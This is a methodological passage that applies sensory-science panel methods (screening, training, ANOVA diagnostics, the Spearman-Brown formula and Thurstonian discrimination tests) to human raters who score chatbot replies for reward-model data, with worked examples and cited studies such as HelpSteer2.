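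Screening tests vary in difficulty. For the malaria tablets, candidates had to put three caffeine solutions in order of bitterness, which someone guessing would do correctly one time in six. *Aromatypicity of Austrian Pinot Blanc Wines* set a harder test. Candidates had to pick the odd sample out of three in at least 8 of 12 trials, which someone guessing would do about 2% of the time. Of 38 people who attended the training, 12 qualified. *Chemical and Sensory Characterization of Cabernet Sauvignon Wines* chose 12 of 40 experienced assessors for their ability to identify odours, remember flavours and describe them, and then trained them for 90 hours.

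A written version for the chat panel could ask candidates to read the definition of a formulaic opening and then rank five sentences by how formulaic they are. A candidate who guessed would have a 1 in 120 chance of getting the order right. Candidates could also explain in their own words how two replies differ, which would show whether they can do more than state a preference.

**Training.** In the edition of the standard published by SIST (2023), Slovenia's standards body, the exercises begin with detecting a stimulus and telling its intensities apart. Trainees then practise describing what they perceive and using scales, before they move on to the particular product. For the chat panel, the later stages might run as follows:

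1. The assessors study the five reference sentences, then score 20 others and compare their scores with the panel leader's answers and reasons.
2. Each assessor scores 40 full replies alone.
3. The leader shows each assessor where their scores depart from the references.
4. The panel discusses the replies with the widest spread of scores, and the leader adds a rule or reference where the scale was unclear.
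5. Everyone scores 40 new replies, a few of them twice.

Assessors score alone before the discussion so that a confident colleague could not sway the others before their disagreements were known. The discussion may also show that an attribute needs more training time. Mihnea and colleagues' novices struggled to agree on how astringent the samples were, so the researchers spent four of the 15 sessions on astringency. They also served one sample twice in every session to check whether the novices scored it the same way both times. In the café latte study, panellists who gave inconsistent scores received extra feedback and practice with the references.

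Some AI researchers already use a short version of this sequence. For *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), graduate students judged insights a system had drawn from charts. Before scoring alone, they studied examples, then scored a pilot set together and discussed how they understood each part of the rubric.

The retest needs new replies, because assessors may remember what the group decided about the old ones. In *ProcessPrefBench*, two annotators' initial agreement on users' preferences had a kappa of 0.27. After calibration, they gave exactly the same score 80% of the time, and the 95% interval for kappa was 0.52 to 0.87. The paper warns that this later agreement does not measure reliability on held-out material.

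A retest can also show that assessors disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

The panel in *Descriptive Sensory Analysis of Gluten-Containing and Gluten-Free Chocolate Chip Cookies* (Ola, Hogan and Seo, 2025) had one of the shorter training programmes, but its seven members were already very experienced.

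| Panel | Experience beforehand | Preparation for the study | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies, Ola and colleagues | Over 1,000 hours each | 6 hours on the lexicon and 12 hours of training | 33 |
| Café latte, Lee and colleagues | Passed screening tests | Three months, at about 16 hours a month | 25 |
| Rakı, Darıcı | At least 300 hours of training each | Six sessions | 37 |
| Grüner Veltliner wine | Earlier panels on alcoholic drinks | 14 hours over four weeks | 40 |
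| Red wine, Mihnea and colleagues | Little experience of wine | 15 hours | 5 |

Ola and colleagues' 18 hours are therefore a poor guide for a company starting with novices. In the red wine study, 15 hours covered only five attributes, and the results were mixed. No comparable figures exist for chat replies. Learning to assess them may take less time because everyone already has practice in reading.

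Total training time also depends on the number of assessors. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators, and training each for 12 hours would have taken 12,000 hours. The same training for a panel of eight takes 96 hours, so it is worth training a few people well and having each score many replies.

Hours alone don't show that training has worked. Ola and colleagues continued training until the assessors applied the definitions and references consistently. *Matrix‐Dependent Sweet–Sour Psychophysics* required a relative error below 10% when assessors rated the same concentration. Skills can also fade. Wine panellists at the University of Pisa must requalify every year, according to *Wearable Sensors for Assessing the Role of Olfactory Training*.

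### Why agreement rose in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA released in 2024, looks like good evidence that clearer instructions make abstract judgements more reliable. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 to 0.706 while the team clarified the guidelines, and ended at 0.791. These kappas count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The table gives the kappas for all five attributes and each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the final data.

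| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | After final filtering | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

In the last step, the team clarified nothing and only dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which annotators' helpfulness scores for a response differed by more than two points. Agreement on helpfulness and correctness rose by about 0.08, but agreement on complexity and verbosity rose by only 0.01. This is the expected result of filtering for agreement on helpfulness, since correctness scores closely follow helpfulness scores and verbosity scores don't.

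The earlier rise, from 0.465 to 0.706, had several causes. The team clarified the rules for difficult cases, such as whether to consider earlier turns of the conversation when judging coherence. When the first three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more scored the sample, and the team kept only the three most similar annotations. The vendor also had people review every annotation and removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. By the end, the project had excluded about half of its annotations.

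Keeping only the most similar answers can produce high measured agreement even when people answer at random. Suppose five people toss coins to decide whether each chat reply is natural. At least three of the five will always match, so keeping three matching answers for each reply gives a kappa of 1. The effect in HelpSteer2 was much smaller because most samples had only three annotations, but the extra annotations went to exactly the samples where people disagreed.

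A companion dataset shows that filtering alone can raise measured agreement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators which of two responses was better and by how much. The raw kappa was 0.489. Keeping the three most similar annotations for each task and dropping the 10% of tasks with the widest remaining spread raised it to 0.843. Removing tasks whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. All three figures come from the same set of annotations, so clearer rules did not cause the increase.

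That increase is larger than HelpSteer2's, so filtering could in principle account for all of HelpSteer2's, but it probably doesn't. Agreement on verbosity rose by 0.19 in the earlier stage, which selection on helpfulness can't easily explain. Clearer rules or the removal of careless annotators might explain it, but the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

An experiment could separate the effect of new instructions from the effect of filtering. The company in the illustration would randomly give half of its assessors the old instructions and half the new ones, have both groups score the same new replies, and calculate agreement before removing anything. Suppose kappa is 0.45 with the old instructions and 0.60 with the new. The new instructions then account for a gain of 0.15. If filtering later raises kappa to 0.80, the other 0.20 comes from removing disagreement.

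Later work put more effort into recruitment. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 people compared responses. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed work experience in software. Agreement (kappa) was 0.890, but this was again measured after filtering. The team attributes the high agreement to the filtering as well as to recruitment and quality control.

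The annotators from the two vendors also used the scale differently. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one response clearly better, while Translated's gave more hedged answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements. Translated's annotators may also have compared responses that were more alike.

Filtering has a particular drawback for abstract qualities. HelpSteer3 removed samples with large disagreements because the task might be "overly subjective" or annotators might have missed something important. If the company filters its naturalness labels this way, it will lose many of the replies that customers would disagree about, and the reward model will have to score replies like the ones it removed without having seen any in training.

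### Trained and untrained tasters

Mihnea and colleagues' study is a useful test of what training adds, because they compared their 13 trained novices with 10 winemakers whose only preparation was a one-hour discussion. Both panels scored 12 red wines for astringency, sweetness, sourness, bitterness and the burning sensation of alcohol.

The trained panel did well on astringency, finding three significant differences between wines where the winemakers found one. But it struggled with the other attributes and found no significant differences in bitterness. The winemakers distinguished the wines better on those attributes. Overall, the two panels' consistency and agreement did not differ significantly.

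The novices did better on astringency than on the other attributes, but they didn't score any wines before they were trained, so the study can't show whether training improved only their judgement of astringency. They may have done better on it because they practised it more, because the wines differed more in astringency, or both. The researchers chose the wines to cover a wide range of tannin levels, and tannins cause astringency. On the other attributes, the average scores of the highest and lowest wines rarely differed by more than two points out of ten.

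The winemakers' results suggest that experience can replace some training. Experienced support agents might therefore need less practice to judge chat replies. But they may be too used to stock phrases to notice them, so the company should test these agents on the references like everyone else.

*Differences in Astringency Subqualities Evaluated by Consumers and Trained Assessors* (Rinaldi, Vecchio and Moio, 2021) compares trained assessors with ordinary drinkers more directly. Thirteen trained assessors and 150 regular wine drinkers ticked which of six terms applied to Sangiovese wines. The drinkers had read definitions of the terms but had no practice using them. Both groups chose "dry" most often, but the assessors ticked it for 76% of the wines on average and the drinkers for 40%. The assessors ticked all the terms more readily, which Rinaldi and colleagues attribute to greater certainty.

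Overall, the two groups described the wines fairly similarly, except for some of the most expensive. For two wines at about €20, most consumers chose the negative terms "dry", "hard" and "aggressive", while the trained assessors chose "silk", "velvet" and "mouthcoat". Rinaldi and colleagues think ageing in oak explains the difference, because the consumers experienced its effects as dry and bitter.

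The groups differed in more than training, since the consumers saw the bottles while the trained assessors drank from black glasses without knowing which wine they had. The terms also mixed description with approval, since the researchers counted three as positive and three as negative. Even so, consumers tended to like wines less when the trained assessors found them silky. A company that had asked only the trained panel might have tried to make its wine silkier.

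### Do trained assessors still represent users?

Training makes assessors less like the people who will use the product. A customer waiting for a parcel hasn't studied five reference sentences and may not notice a formulaic opening. Training might also make assessors agree by teaching them to give the expected answer rather than to perceive the reply more accurately.

*Effect of Product Involvement on Panels' Vocabulary Generation* compared a panel of craft beer drinkers with a panel of people who didn't drink beer. Before training, the panels differed in which beers they perceived as similar. The researchers no longer found a difference after a short period of training. The non-drinkers may have learned to notice what the craft drinkers noticed, or both panels may have learned to sort beers in the way the training suggested.

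An outside measure can help show whether assessors have learned to judge a quality or only to use the scale in the same way. When Mihnea and colleagues' trained panel tasted wines from one grape variety at a time, its astringency scores correlated closely with tannin content (0.86, where 1 is perfect), so the panel had learned more than a shared way of using the scale. When the panel tasted wines from different grapes together, the correlation fell to 0.42 and was no longer significant, although each assessor tasted only half of those wines.

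To measure how formulaic a reply's opening is, the company could count how many archived replies begin with almost the same sentence. If trained assessors' scores match this count more closely than untrained assessors' scores do, the trained assessors have become better at judging the attribute. Naturalness as a whole has no such measure, so high agreement after training is much weaker evidence that assessors have become better at judging it.

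If the panel leader gives feedback by comparing each assessor with the panel's average, an assessor's safest strategy is to guess what colleagues will say. It is better to compare assessors with references whose scores follow from the definition, because an assessor who disagrees with everyone else can then turn out to be right.

Some disagreement is also worth keeping. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to check preference data, concludes that some preferences remain ill-defined or differ between people even under a structured protocol. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) tested whether such disagreement harms training by using only comparisons where three annotators agreed about which response was more engaging to train some reward models, and including conflicting labels for others. The data with lower agreement still worked well, though the paper cautions that tasks requiring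 factual precision may need stricter standards.

Sensory scientists would answer that affective tests, not trained panels, are meant to represent consumers. Lee and colleagues had eight trained assessors describe the lattes and 77 other people rate how much they liked them. Darıcı used eight trained assessors and 100 consumers for rakı, and the panel rewrote its technical terms in everyday language before the consumers saw them.

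The consumers in Darıcı's study fell into two groups with opposite tastes. Older, frequent drinkers preferred complex, strong rakı that was harsh on the throat, while younger, occasional drinkers wanted something smoother. The trained panel's descriptions helped identify what each group liked.

Assessors can score "formulaic opening" without saying whether they like it. Naturalness is more difficult because the description and the preference are hard to separate. If a company trains people to choose the more natural reply and then treats their choices as what customers want, it is using the same panel to describe replies and to measure customer preference.

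We can decide when this is a problem by using the three annotator roles described in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026). Annotators may extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have authority to decide how a system should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

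How annotators should be chosen and checked depends on their role. When they extend the developers' judgement, it makes sense to train them on worked examples and remove those who keep diverging. Agreement between annotators is a fair check in that role, and also when they provide evidence about facts. But when they provide evidence about a population's preferences, or have authority of their own, they should be representative, and Coyne advises against using agreement to validate their answers. Low agreement may accurately reflect real differences between people.

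Applied to the illustration, the roles might look like this:

| Question | Role | Who should answer | Is agreement a fair check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How formulaic is the opening? | Extension | Assessors trained on the company's references | Yes |
| Is the delivery date correct? | Evidence about a fact | Anyone who can look up the parcel | Yes |
| Which reply do customers find more natural? | Evidence about preferences | A representative sample of customers, without training | No |
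| Should the assistant sound so human that people mistake it for a person? | Authority | A representative group of the public | No |

The division of labour in sensory testing therefore fits Coyne's scheme quite well. A descriptive panel extends the company's definitions or reports facts, and consumers provide evidence about preferences. Coyne also recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, with a different procedure for each. The scheme also includes questions about who has the right to decide, which the distinction between describing and liking leaves out. Neither a trained panel nor a survey of customers' tastes can settle those questions.

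For questions of style, such as whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, Coyne favours extension, possibly combined with evidence about customers. These questions have no objective answer, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. On this view, the company in the illustration may train its assessors to apply its own idea of naturalness, but it can't present the result as what the public finds natural.

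OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and Coyne notes that they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The same rule would defeat the purpose of a project that claimed to represent users. It is less clear whether HelpSteer2 was right to remove annotators who often disagreed with others. Removing them makes sense if helpfulness has a correct answer or NVIDIA's guidelines define it, but not if the scores are meant to show how much people's views of helpfulness vary.

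When instructions are unclear, annotators have to choose their own role. One may apply company policy, another their own taste, and a third a guess at what most people would say. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why agreement in preference data is often low. If so, the company could reduce the disagreement without training assessors, by asking its panel "How many of our customers would this sentence suit?" and its customers "Which of these replies would you rather receive?"

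## Testing whether assessors discriminate, repeat themselves and agree

After training, the company in the illustration needs to know whether its assessors can do the job. Suppose their scores for one attribute have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.3. That is low, but it doesn't show the panel leader what to fix. One assessor may be careless, another may avoid the ends of the scale, a third may understand the definition differently, or the replies may hardly differ on that attribute. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) lists several faults of this kind and concludes that it is "quite difficult to say what is going on when raters disagree".

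Sensory scientists separate these faults by having every assessor score every sample at least twice. They then use analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the scores among its possible sources.

### What a score contains

The usual model treats each score as a sum:

score = mean + sample + assessor + sample-by-assessor + error

The mean is the average of all the scores. The other terms each answer a different question:

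- **Sample** is how far one reply's average lies from the overall mean. If these differences are large compared with the disagreement between assessors, the panel can discriminate between the replies.
- **Assessor** is how much higher or lower one person scores than the others do, across all replies.
- **Sample-by-assessor** is how far one person's view of a particular reply departs from the panel's, after allowing for that person's general level. Statisticians call it an interaction.
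- **Error** is the variation between one person's scores for the same reply on different occasions, so it measures repeatability.

It is normal for some assessors to give higher scores overall than others. López-López, Sánchez-Gómez and colleagues (2019), in *Panel and Panelist Performance in the Sensory Evaluation of Black Ripe Olives*, had 14 experienced assessors score eight samples on 33 attributes in three sessions. The assessor term was significant for every attribute, meaning that average scores differed between assessors. These differences did no harm because everyone scored every sample, so they cancelled out. They don't cancel out in most preference data, where different people score different replies.

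The interaction is harder to interpret. For the redness of the olives' skin, one assessor gave the highest score to a sample that another ranked second lowest. But some assessors also used a narrower part of the scale than others, which produces an interaction even when everyone ranks the samples in the same order.

### Three assessors and four replies

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla score four chat replies for match of register, from 0 (no match) to 10 (perfect match), then score the same replies again a week later. Each cell shows both scores, with the average in brackets.

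| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 1 (1) | 2, 4 (3) | 7, 7 (7) | 9, 9 (9) | 5 |
| Ben | 7, 7 (7) | 7, 8 (7.5) | 9, 8 (8.5) | 9, 9 (9) | 8 |
| Carla | 7, 7 (7) | 6, 6 (6) | 5, 3 (4) | 3, 3 (3) | 5 |
| Panel average | 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 6 |

Ben uses only the top of the scale. Carla has read the scale backwards and gives high scores to poor matches. Alpha for the three sets of averages is −0.24, which is less agreement than expected by chance. Even Ana and Ben, who rank the replies identically, have an alpha of only 0.15, because Ben's scores are higher and closer together.

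The sample term is based on how far each reply's average is from the overall mean of 6. These distances are −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and their squares add up to 2.5. Each average comes from six scores, so the sum of squares is 6 × 2.5 = 15. The other terms are calculated in the same way. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent differences it contains, gives the mean square.

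| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Assessor | 48 | 2 | 24 |
| Sample-by-assessor | 90 | 6 | 15 |
| Error | 5 | 12 | 0.42 |

The panel as a whole doesn't discriminate between the samples. The usual test divides the mean square for samples by the mean square for the interaction between assessors and samples. Here that gives 5 / 15, or 0.33, and a significant result would need at least 4.8. The assessors repeat their own scores closely, since the error is tiny. But the interaction is 36 times as large as the error, so they consistently disagree with each other about the samples.

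Analysing each assessor separately shows how they differ. The discrimination ratio below divides the variation in an assessor's scores across replies by that assessor's own error, and a ratio above 6.6 is significant at the 5% level. The slope is how many points an assessor's score rises when the panel average rises by one point.

| | Discrimination ratio | Error variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
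| Ana | 53.3 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Ben | 6.7 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Carla | 13.3 | 0.50 | −2 |

All three assessors can tell the replies apart, even though the panel as a whole can't. Ben has the smallest error, but only because he uses so little of the scale, and he discriminates the least. Carla's negative slope shows that her scores are reversed.

Ben's slope of 1 looks normal only because Carla's reversed scores have narrowed the panel averages to a two-point range, the same as the range of Ben's scores. The panel leader should therefore deal with negative slopes first, then recalculate the others. With only three assessors, the leader should also check Carla and Ana against the reference examples.

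### Separating scale range from disagreement

The mixed assessor model splits the interaction in two. It fits a straight line for each assessor against the panel averages and counts differences between the slopes as differences in scale range. Whatever the lines can't explain counts as disagreement:

sample-by-assessor = (slope − 1) × (panel average for the sample − overall mean) + disagreement

For the scores above, the model attributes the entire interaction to scale range and none to disagreement, because a line with a negative slope fits Carla's averages perfectly. But an assessor who reverses the scale, as Carla does, still needs correcting.

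Suppose instead that Carla had read the scale correctly, with averages of 4, 3, 7 and 6 and the same error as before. She now agrees that the last two replies match better than the first two, but she reverses the order within each pair. The slopes become 1.76 for Ana, 0.44 for Ben and 0.80 for Carla, and the analysis looks like this:

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
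|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 75 | 3 | 25 |
| Sample-by-assessor, in total | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| of which scale range | 23.28 | 2 | 11.64 |
| of which disagreement | 6.72 | 4 | 1.68 |
| Error | 5 | 12 | 0.42 |

Over three quarters of the interaction comes from differences in scale range. The remaining disagreement is four times the error, so Carla's different order is probably not due to chance. Separating scale range from disagreement also makes the test of the samples more sensitive. The ordinary analysis compares 25 with 5 and gives a p-value of about 0.045. The mixed assessor model compares 25 with 1.68 and gives about 0.012, because it no longer counts Ben's narrow range as noise.

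Differences in scale range can account for all the apparent disagreement in real data too. *The Multiplicative Mixed Model with the mumm R package* (Pødenphant, Kristensen and Brockhoff, 2018) reanalysed a test in which eight assessors scored 12 combinations of television and picture, twice each, for how much of the picture the screen cut off. The assessors' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 1.85. Differences in slope were highly significant (p = 0.0000003), but disagreement was not (p = 0.45). A panel leader who saw only the large interaction might have rewritten a definition that the assessors already understood.

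Scaling differences between assessors are common. *Taking individual scaling differences into account* (2015) found them in 45.3% of the attributes it examined. Allowing for them raised the share of attributes that showed significant differences between products from 60.3% to 66.1%.

Some of those extra findings may be false. *Critical evaluation of assessor difference correction approaches in sensory analysis* (2023) showed that the mixed assessor model can overstate the significance of product differences when some assessors are more consistent than others, which is the case in practice. The paper recommends shuffling the scores many times to see how large the test statistic becomes by chance.

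A simpler correction is to standardise the scores by dividing each assessor's scores by their spread. But *Correcting for different use of the scale* (2008), which used a cheese panel, found that this works only under quite restrictive assumptions. For example, an assessor who can't tell the samples apart also has a narrow spread, and dividing by it only magnifies the noise.

### What to change

In *Sensory variation of landrace peas (Pisum sativum L.)*, Westling, Leino and colleagues (2024) trained students for 20 hours and had them score three varieties of pea in each of two evaluations. They reported discrimination and repeatability for each of 20 attributes, which is the sort of report a panel leader needs. They left out one assessor who repeated scores poorly in both evaluations. In the table, which shows five of the attributes, a small p-value means the panel told the peas apart, and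 a small error means assessors repeated their scores.

| Attribute | Discrimination, first evaluation (p) | Error, first evaluation | Discrimination, second evaluation (p) | Error, second evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sour taste | below 0.001 | 11.04 | below 0.001 | 9.80 |
| Nutty taste | below 0.001 | 16.38 | below 0.001 | 14.41 |
| Fermented odour | below 0.001 | 13.83 | below 0.001 | 16.96 |
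| Cacao taste | below 0.001 | 11.25 | 0.013 | 2.89 |
| Spicy taste | below 0.001 | 15.28 | 0.325 | 7.54 |

Sour taste did well on both measures. Westling and colleagues rated repeatability as poor for nutty taste in the first evaluation and for fermented odour in the second, yet the panel still distinguished the peas on both attributes. Averaging over assessors and replicates evidently removed enough of the error for the differences to show. The ratings are based on percentiles, so "poor" means worse than most other results, not necessarily too inaccurate to use.

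Spicy taste shows the opposite pattern. Its error halved in the second evaluation, but the panel could no longer tell the peas apart by spiciness, probably because those three varieties weren't spicy. Assessors can easily repeat a score for something that isn't there, so good repeatability means little without discrimination.

Attributes that are almost absent can also produce false alarms about individual assessors. Juhász, Penksza and Sipos (2020), in *Effect of xylo‐oligosaccharides (XOS) addition on technological and sensory attributes of cookies*, checked 27 attributes with a table that adds scale range to the usual measures of repeatability, discrimination and agreement. The table flagged differences in range only for off-taste and after-taste, which averaged 0.05 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 100. When nearly every score is zero, one assessor who notices a faint trace seems to use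 a much wider range than everyone else.

The same caution applies to the cherry panel in Frangipane, Costantini and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the Sensory, Nutritional, and Volatile Properties of Two Local Sweet Cherry*. Two of its eight assessors disagreed with the panel, one on astringency and one on bitterness. Neither attribute averaged more than 1.4 out of 10 for either kind of cherry.

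For the chat panel, the patterns might lead to these decisions:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor has a negative slope or a large error, and the others do well | That person has misread the scale or applies it carelessly | Retrain the assessor on this attribute |
| Assessors repeat their own scores but rank the replies in many different orders | The definition leaves too much open | Rewrite the definition and add references |
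| Assessors form two groups, each of which agrees internally | The attribute covers two perceptions | Split the attribute |
| Nobody separates the replies, and errors are small | The replies don't differ on this attribute | Drop it for these replies, but test it on a wider range |
| Nobody separates the replies, and errors are large | Assessors can't perceive the attribute reliably | Add references and retest, then drop it if that fails |

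**Retraining.** Most assessors need help with particular attributes. López-López and colleagues identified three who needed more training on several attributes and four who needed it on only one each. Some panels improve with practice. In *Recruiting, training and managing a sensory panel in odor nuisance testing*, assessors ranked ten samples by smell strength, and their results were less scattered after more training.

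**Rewriting or splitting.** The pea panel admitted that "corn" was imprecise but kept it because it described something that "buttery" and "nutty" did not. A sharper definition would suit that case better than dropping the term. Splitting an attribute requires evidence that groups of assessors perceive different things. If half the chat panel scores formality under "match of register" and the other half scores friendliness, splitting it into two attributes will restore agreement on each. If both halves perceive the same tone but like it to different degrees, they are scoring their own preferences.

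A panel leader can also drop an assessor, but should set the rule for doing so before looking at the results. Chen, Olarte Mantilla and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory Profiling of Burdekin Plum Leathers and Consumer Acceptability*, removed one of 12 assessors from a test of dried fruit snacks. That assessor was less repeatable than the others, but the researchers also gave as a reason that dark fruit aroma, which interested them, became significant after the removal. If researchers try enough exclusions, they can make something significant by chance, so low repeatability alone would have been a better reason.

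### When poor agreement still gives a dependable mean

An attribute on which individuals agree poorly may still have a reliable average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of the mean of k assessors from the reliability r of one:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between samples. With r = 0.077, noise accounts for 92.3% of the variation in one person's scores, which is 12 times as much as the real differences do. Averaging 60 people divides the noise by 60, so it falls to a fifth of the real differences, and

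R = 60 × 0.077 / (1 + 59 × 0.077) = 4.62 / 5.543 = 0.83

Three such assessors, a typical number for preference data, would give a reliability of 0.20, and 12 would give 0.50. If training raised a single assessor's reliability to 0.5, a panel of five would reach 0.83. Training assessors and recruiting more of them are therefore partly interchangeable.

The formula assumes that the assessors' errors are independent, so a larger panel doesn't correct a shared mistake such as judging naturalness by length. Even a reliable mean may not match any individual's judgment, for example when groups give the same qualities different weights.

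*TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) reports low agreement among untrained consumers, who tasted 215 plant-based foods and rated how similar each was to the animal product it imitates. Each food received at least 100 ratings. Alpha averaged 0.077. Two people who had tasted the same pair of foods put them in the same order 54.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The median person matched the order given by the average of everyone else 65.0% of the time. The best AI system, which was given ingredients, nutrition and photographs, scored 66.1% on the same pairs, so it did about as well as one taster.

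Thomas and colleagues treat 0.825, the split-half reliability of the panel mean, as an approximate ceiling for the AI systems. Researchers normally calculate split-half reliability by dividing a panel into two random halves and correlating their averages. A correlation of 0.825 doesn't mean that 82.5% of pairs are ordered correctly, so it shouldn't be used directly as a ceiling for accuracy on pairs.

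A rough conversion is possible if the scores follow a normal curve. A perfect predictor of the real differences would have a correlation of √0.825, or 0.91, with the panel mean. The expected share of pairs in the right order is then

1/2 + arcsin(0.91) / π ≈ 0.86

If 0.825 is the unadjusted correlation between two half-panels, adjusting for the full panel's size raises it to about 0.90. Either way, the best system has more room to improve than the published ceiling suggests.

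The similarity between 0.825 and the 0.83 calculated above is partly luck. The formula gives 0.89 for 100 ratings per food and 0.81 for half-panels of 50. Alpha also isn't quite the reliability that the formula requires, since it counts differences in how high people rate overall as disagreement. Even so, the average of a hundred tasters gives a fairly dependable ranking, while one taster's ranking is nearly useless.

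### Correcting each rater's scale

Where a full panel design isn't possible, Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts for scale use after training the reward model. For each rater, the method fits a line that converts the reward model's score r into the score that person would give:

predicted score = slope × r + offset

The offset corresponds to the assessor term in the panel model, and the slope to scale range. With few ratings, both estimates are unreliable, so the method pulls them towards the average for all raters. The weight on a person's own estimate is

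weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of true slopes (or offsets) between people and V is the uncertainty of that person's estimate. If V is three times τ², the person's own estimate counts for a quarter and the average for three quarters.

Raj tested this on the ratings of 1,394 PRISM participants. When a single line was used to predict everyone's ratings from the reward scores, the typical error was 25.52 points. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced it to 23.73, and pulling those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.33, an improvement of 8.58% on the single line. Correcting only the offsets improved it by 7.46%, and correcting only the slopes by 0.74%. The offsets still helped when Raj shuffled the reward scores, so most of the improvement came from knowing how generously each person scores.

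The correction left the reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses at 68.3%, because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change one person's ranking. The correction also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, and it needed at least five ratings per person to beat the shared line. People with few ratings and unusual scores are most at risk of worse predictions, because the method pulls them furthest towards the average.

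Whether to correct scores depends on what they are for. In the illustration, references define what a 3 for formulaic opening looks like, so an assessor who gives the same sentence a 1 is using the scale wrongly. But no reference can define how much a customer should like a reply. Suppose one customer gives two replies 20 and 30, and another gives them 80 and 90. Subtracting each customer's average makes their scores identical. That is fine for choosing the better reply, but it hides that the first customer dislikes both.

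Slopes are just as ambiguous, because a rater with a shallow slope may avoid extreme scores or may care little about what the reward model rewards. Raj attributes the differences in slope on PRISM mainly to people's values rather than to noise in their ratings. PEBS keeps much of each person's slope when predicting that person's scores. But if a developer used the fitted slopes to rescale everyone to a common range before training, weak preferences would count as much as strong ones. Flipping the scores of people with negative slopes would be worse, because although it would correct Carla's mistake, it would also record customers who dislike warm replies as liking them.

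The company could mix reference sentences into the ratings to tell whether an assessor scores low in general or dislikes the replies. If someone scores the references too low for formulaic opening and also gives low marks for liking, they may well score low in general, and correcting for that is reasonable. If they give the references their defined scores but still mark every reply low for liking, they probably don't like the replies.

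## Measuring how large a difference assessors can detect

Rating scales show whether a panel can tell replies apart, but the scores also depend on how each assessor uses the scale. Discrimination tests avoid this problem because the assessor only picks one of the samples. The share of correct picks shows how large the difference is compared with the noise in the assessors' perception.

### Thurstone's model

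The model behind these tests comes from Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone observed that people contradict themselves when they compare the same two things again, and concluded that a sample doesn't make the same impression every time. His examples included weights, shades of grey, and the excellence of handwriting and children's drawings, so he meant the model to cover abstract qualities from the start.

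Suppose an assessor in the illustration reads two replies and judges how formulaic their openings are. Each reading produces an impression somewhere on a mental scale, and the impressions of each reply vary around an average in a normal curve. If the spread σ is the same for both replies, the distance between them is

d-prime = (average impression of B − average impression of A) / σ

A d-prime of 1 means that, on average, B seems more formulaic than A by one standard deviation of the noise. The two curves still overlap a good deal, so A will sometimes seem more formulaic than B.

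To find out how often, we need the spread of the difference between two impressions. Both impressions vary, so their difference varies more than either does, by a factor of √2. If Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point, the probability of picking B is

P(correct) = Φ(d-prime / √2)

For a d-prime of 1 this is Φ(0.71), or 76%.

In *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods*, Bi and Kuesten (2025) give a rule of thumb that a d-prime between 0.5 and 1 is small, between 1 and 2 is moderate, and above 2 is large. They add that no single value is meaningful in every application.

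### The same difference in three tests

Sensory scientists use several tests that all estimate d-prime:

- **Two-alternative forced choice (2-AFC).** The assessor gets two samples and picks the one with more of a named attribute.
- **Three-alternative forced choice (3-AFC).** The assessor gets three samples, two of them from the same product, and picks the one with the most of a named attribute.
- **Triangle test.** The assessor gets the same three samples, but only has to pick the odd one out, without knowing what the difference is.

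With a d-prime of 1, assessors are right about 76% of the time in the 2-AFC, 63% in the 3-AFC and 42% in the triangle test. They do worse in the 3-AFC than in the 2-AFC because they have one more sample to confuse with the right one. Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time in both the 3-AFC and the triangle test, so it can't explain why the triangle test is so much harder.

This is because the two questions call for different strategies. Suppose the two samples of A make impressions of −0.8 and 0.9, and the sample of B makes an impression of 1.2. An assessor looking for the strongest sample correctly picks B. An assessor looking for the odd one out notices that 0.9 and 1.2 are close together and wrongly picks the sample at −0.8. Both assessors have the same impressions, but the second has to compare distances, and noise can easily make two samples of the same product seem further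 apart than samples of two different products.

The percentages of correct answers therefore can't be compared across tests, but d-prime can. Bi and Kuesten's *Supplementary Materials* show that 76 correct answers out of 100 in the 2-AFC, 64 in the 3-AFC and 42 in the triangle test all give a d-prime of about 1.

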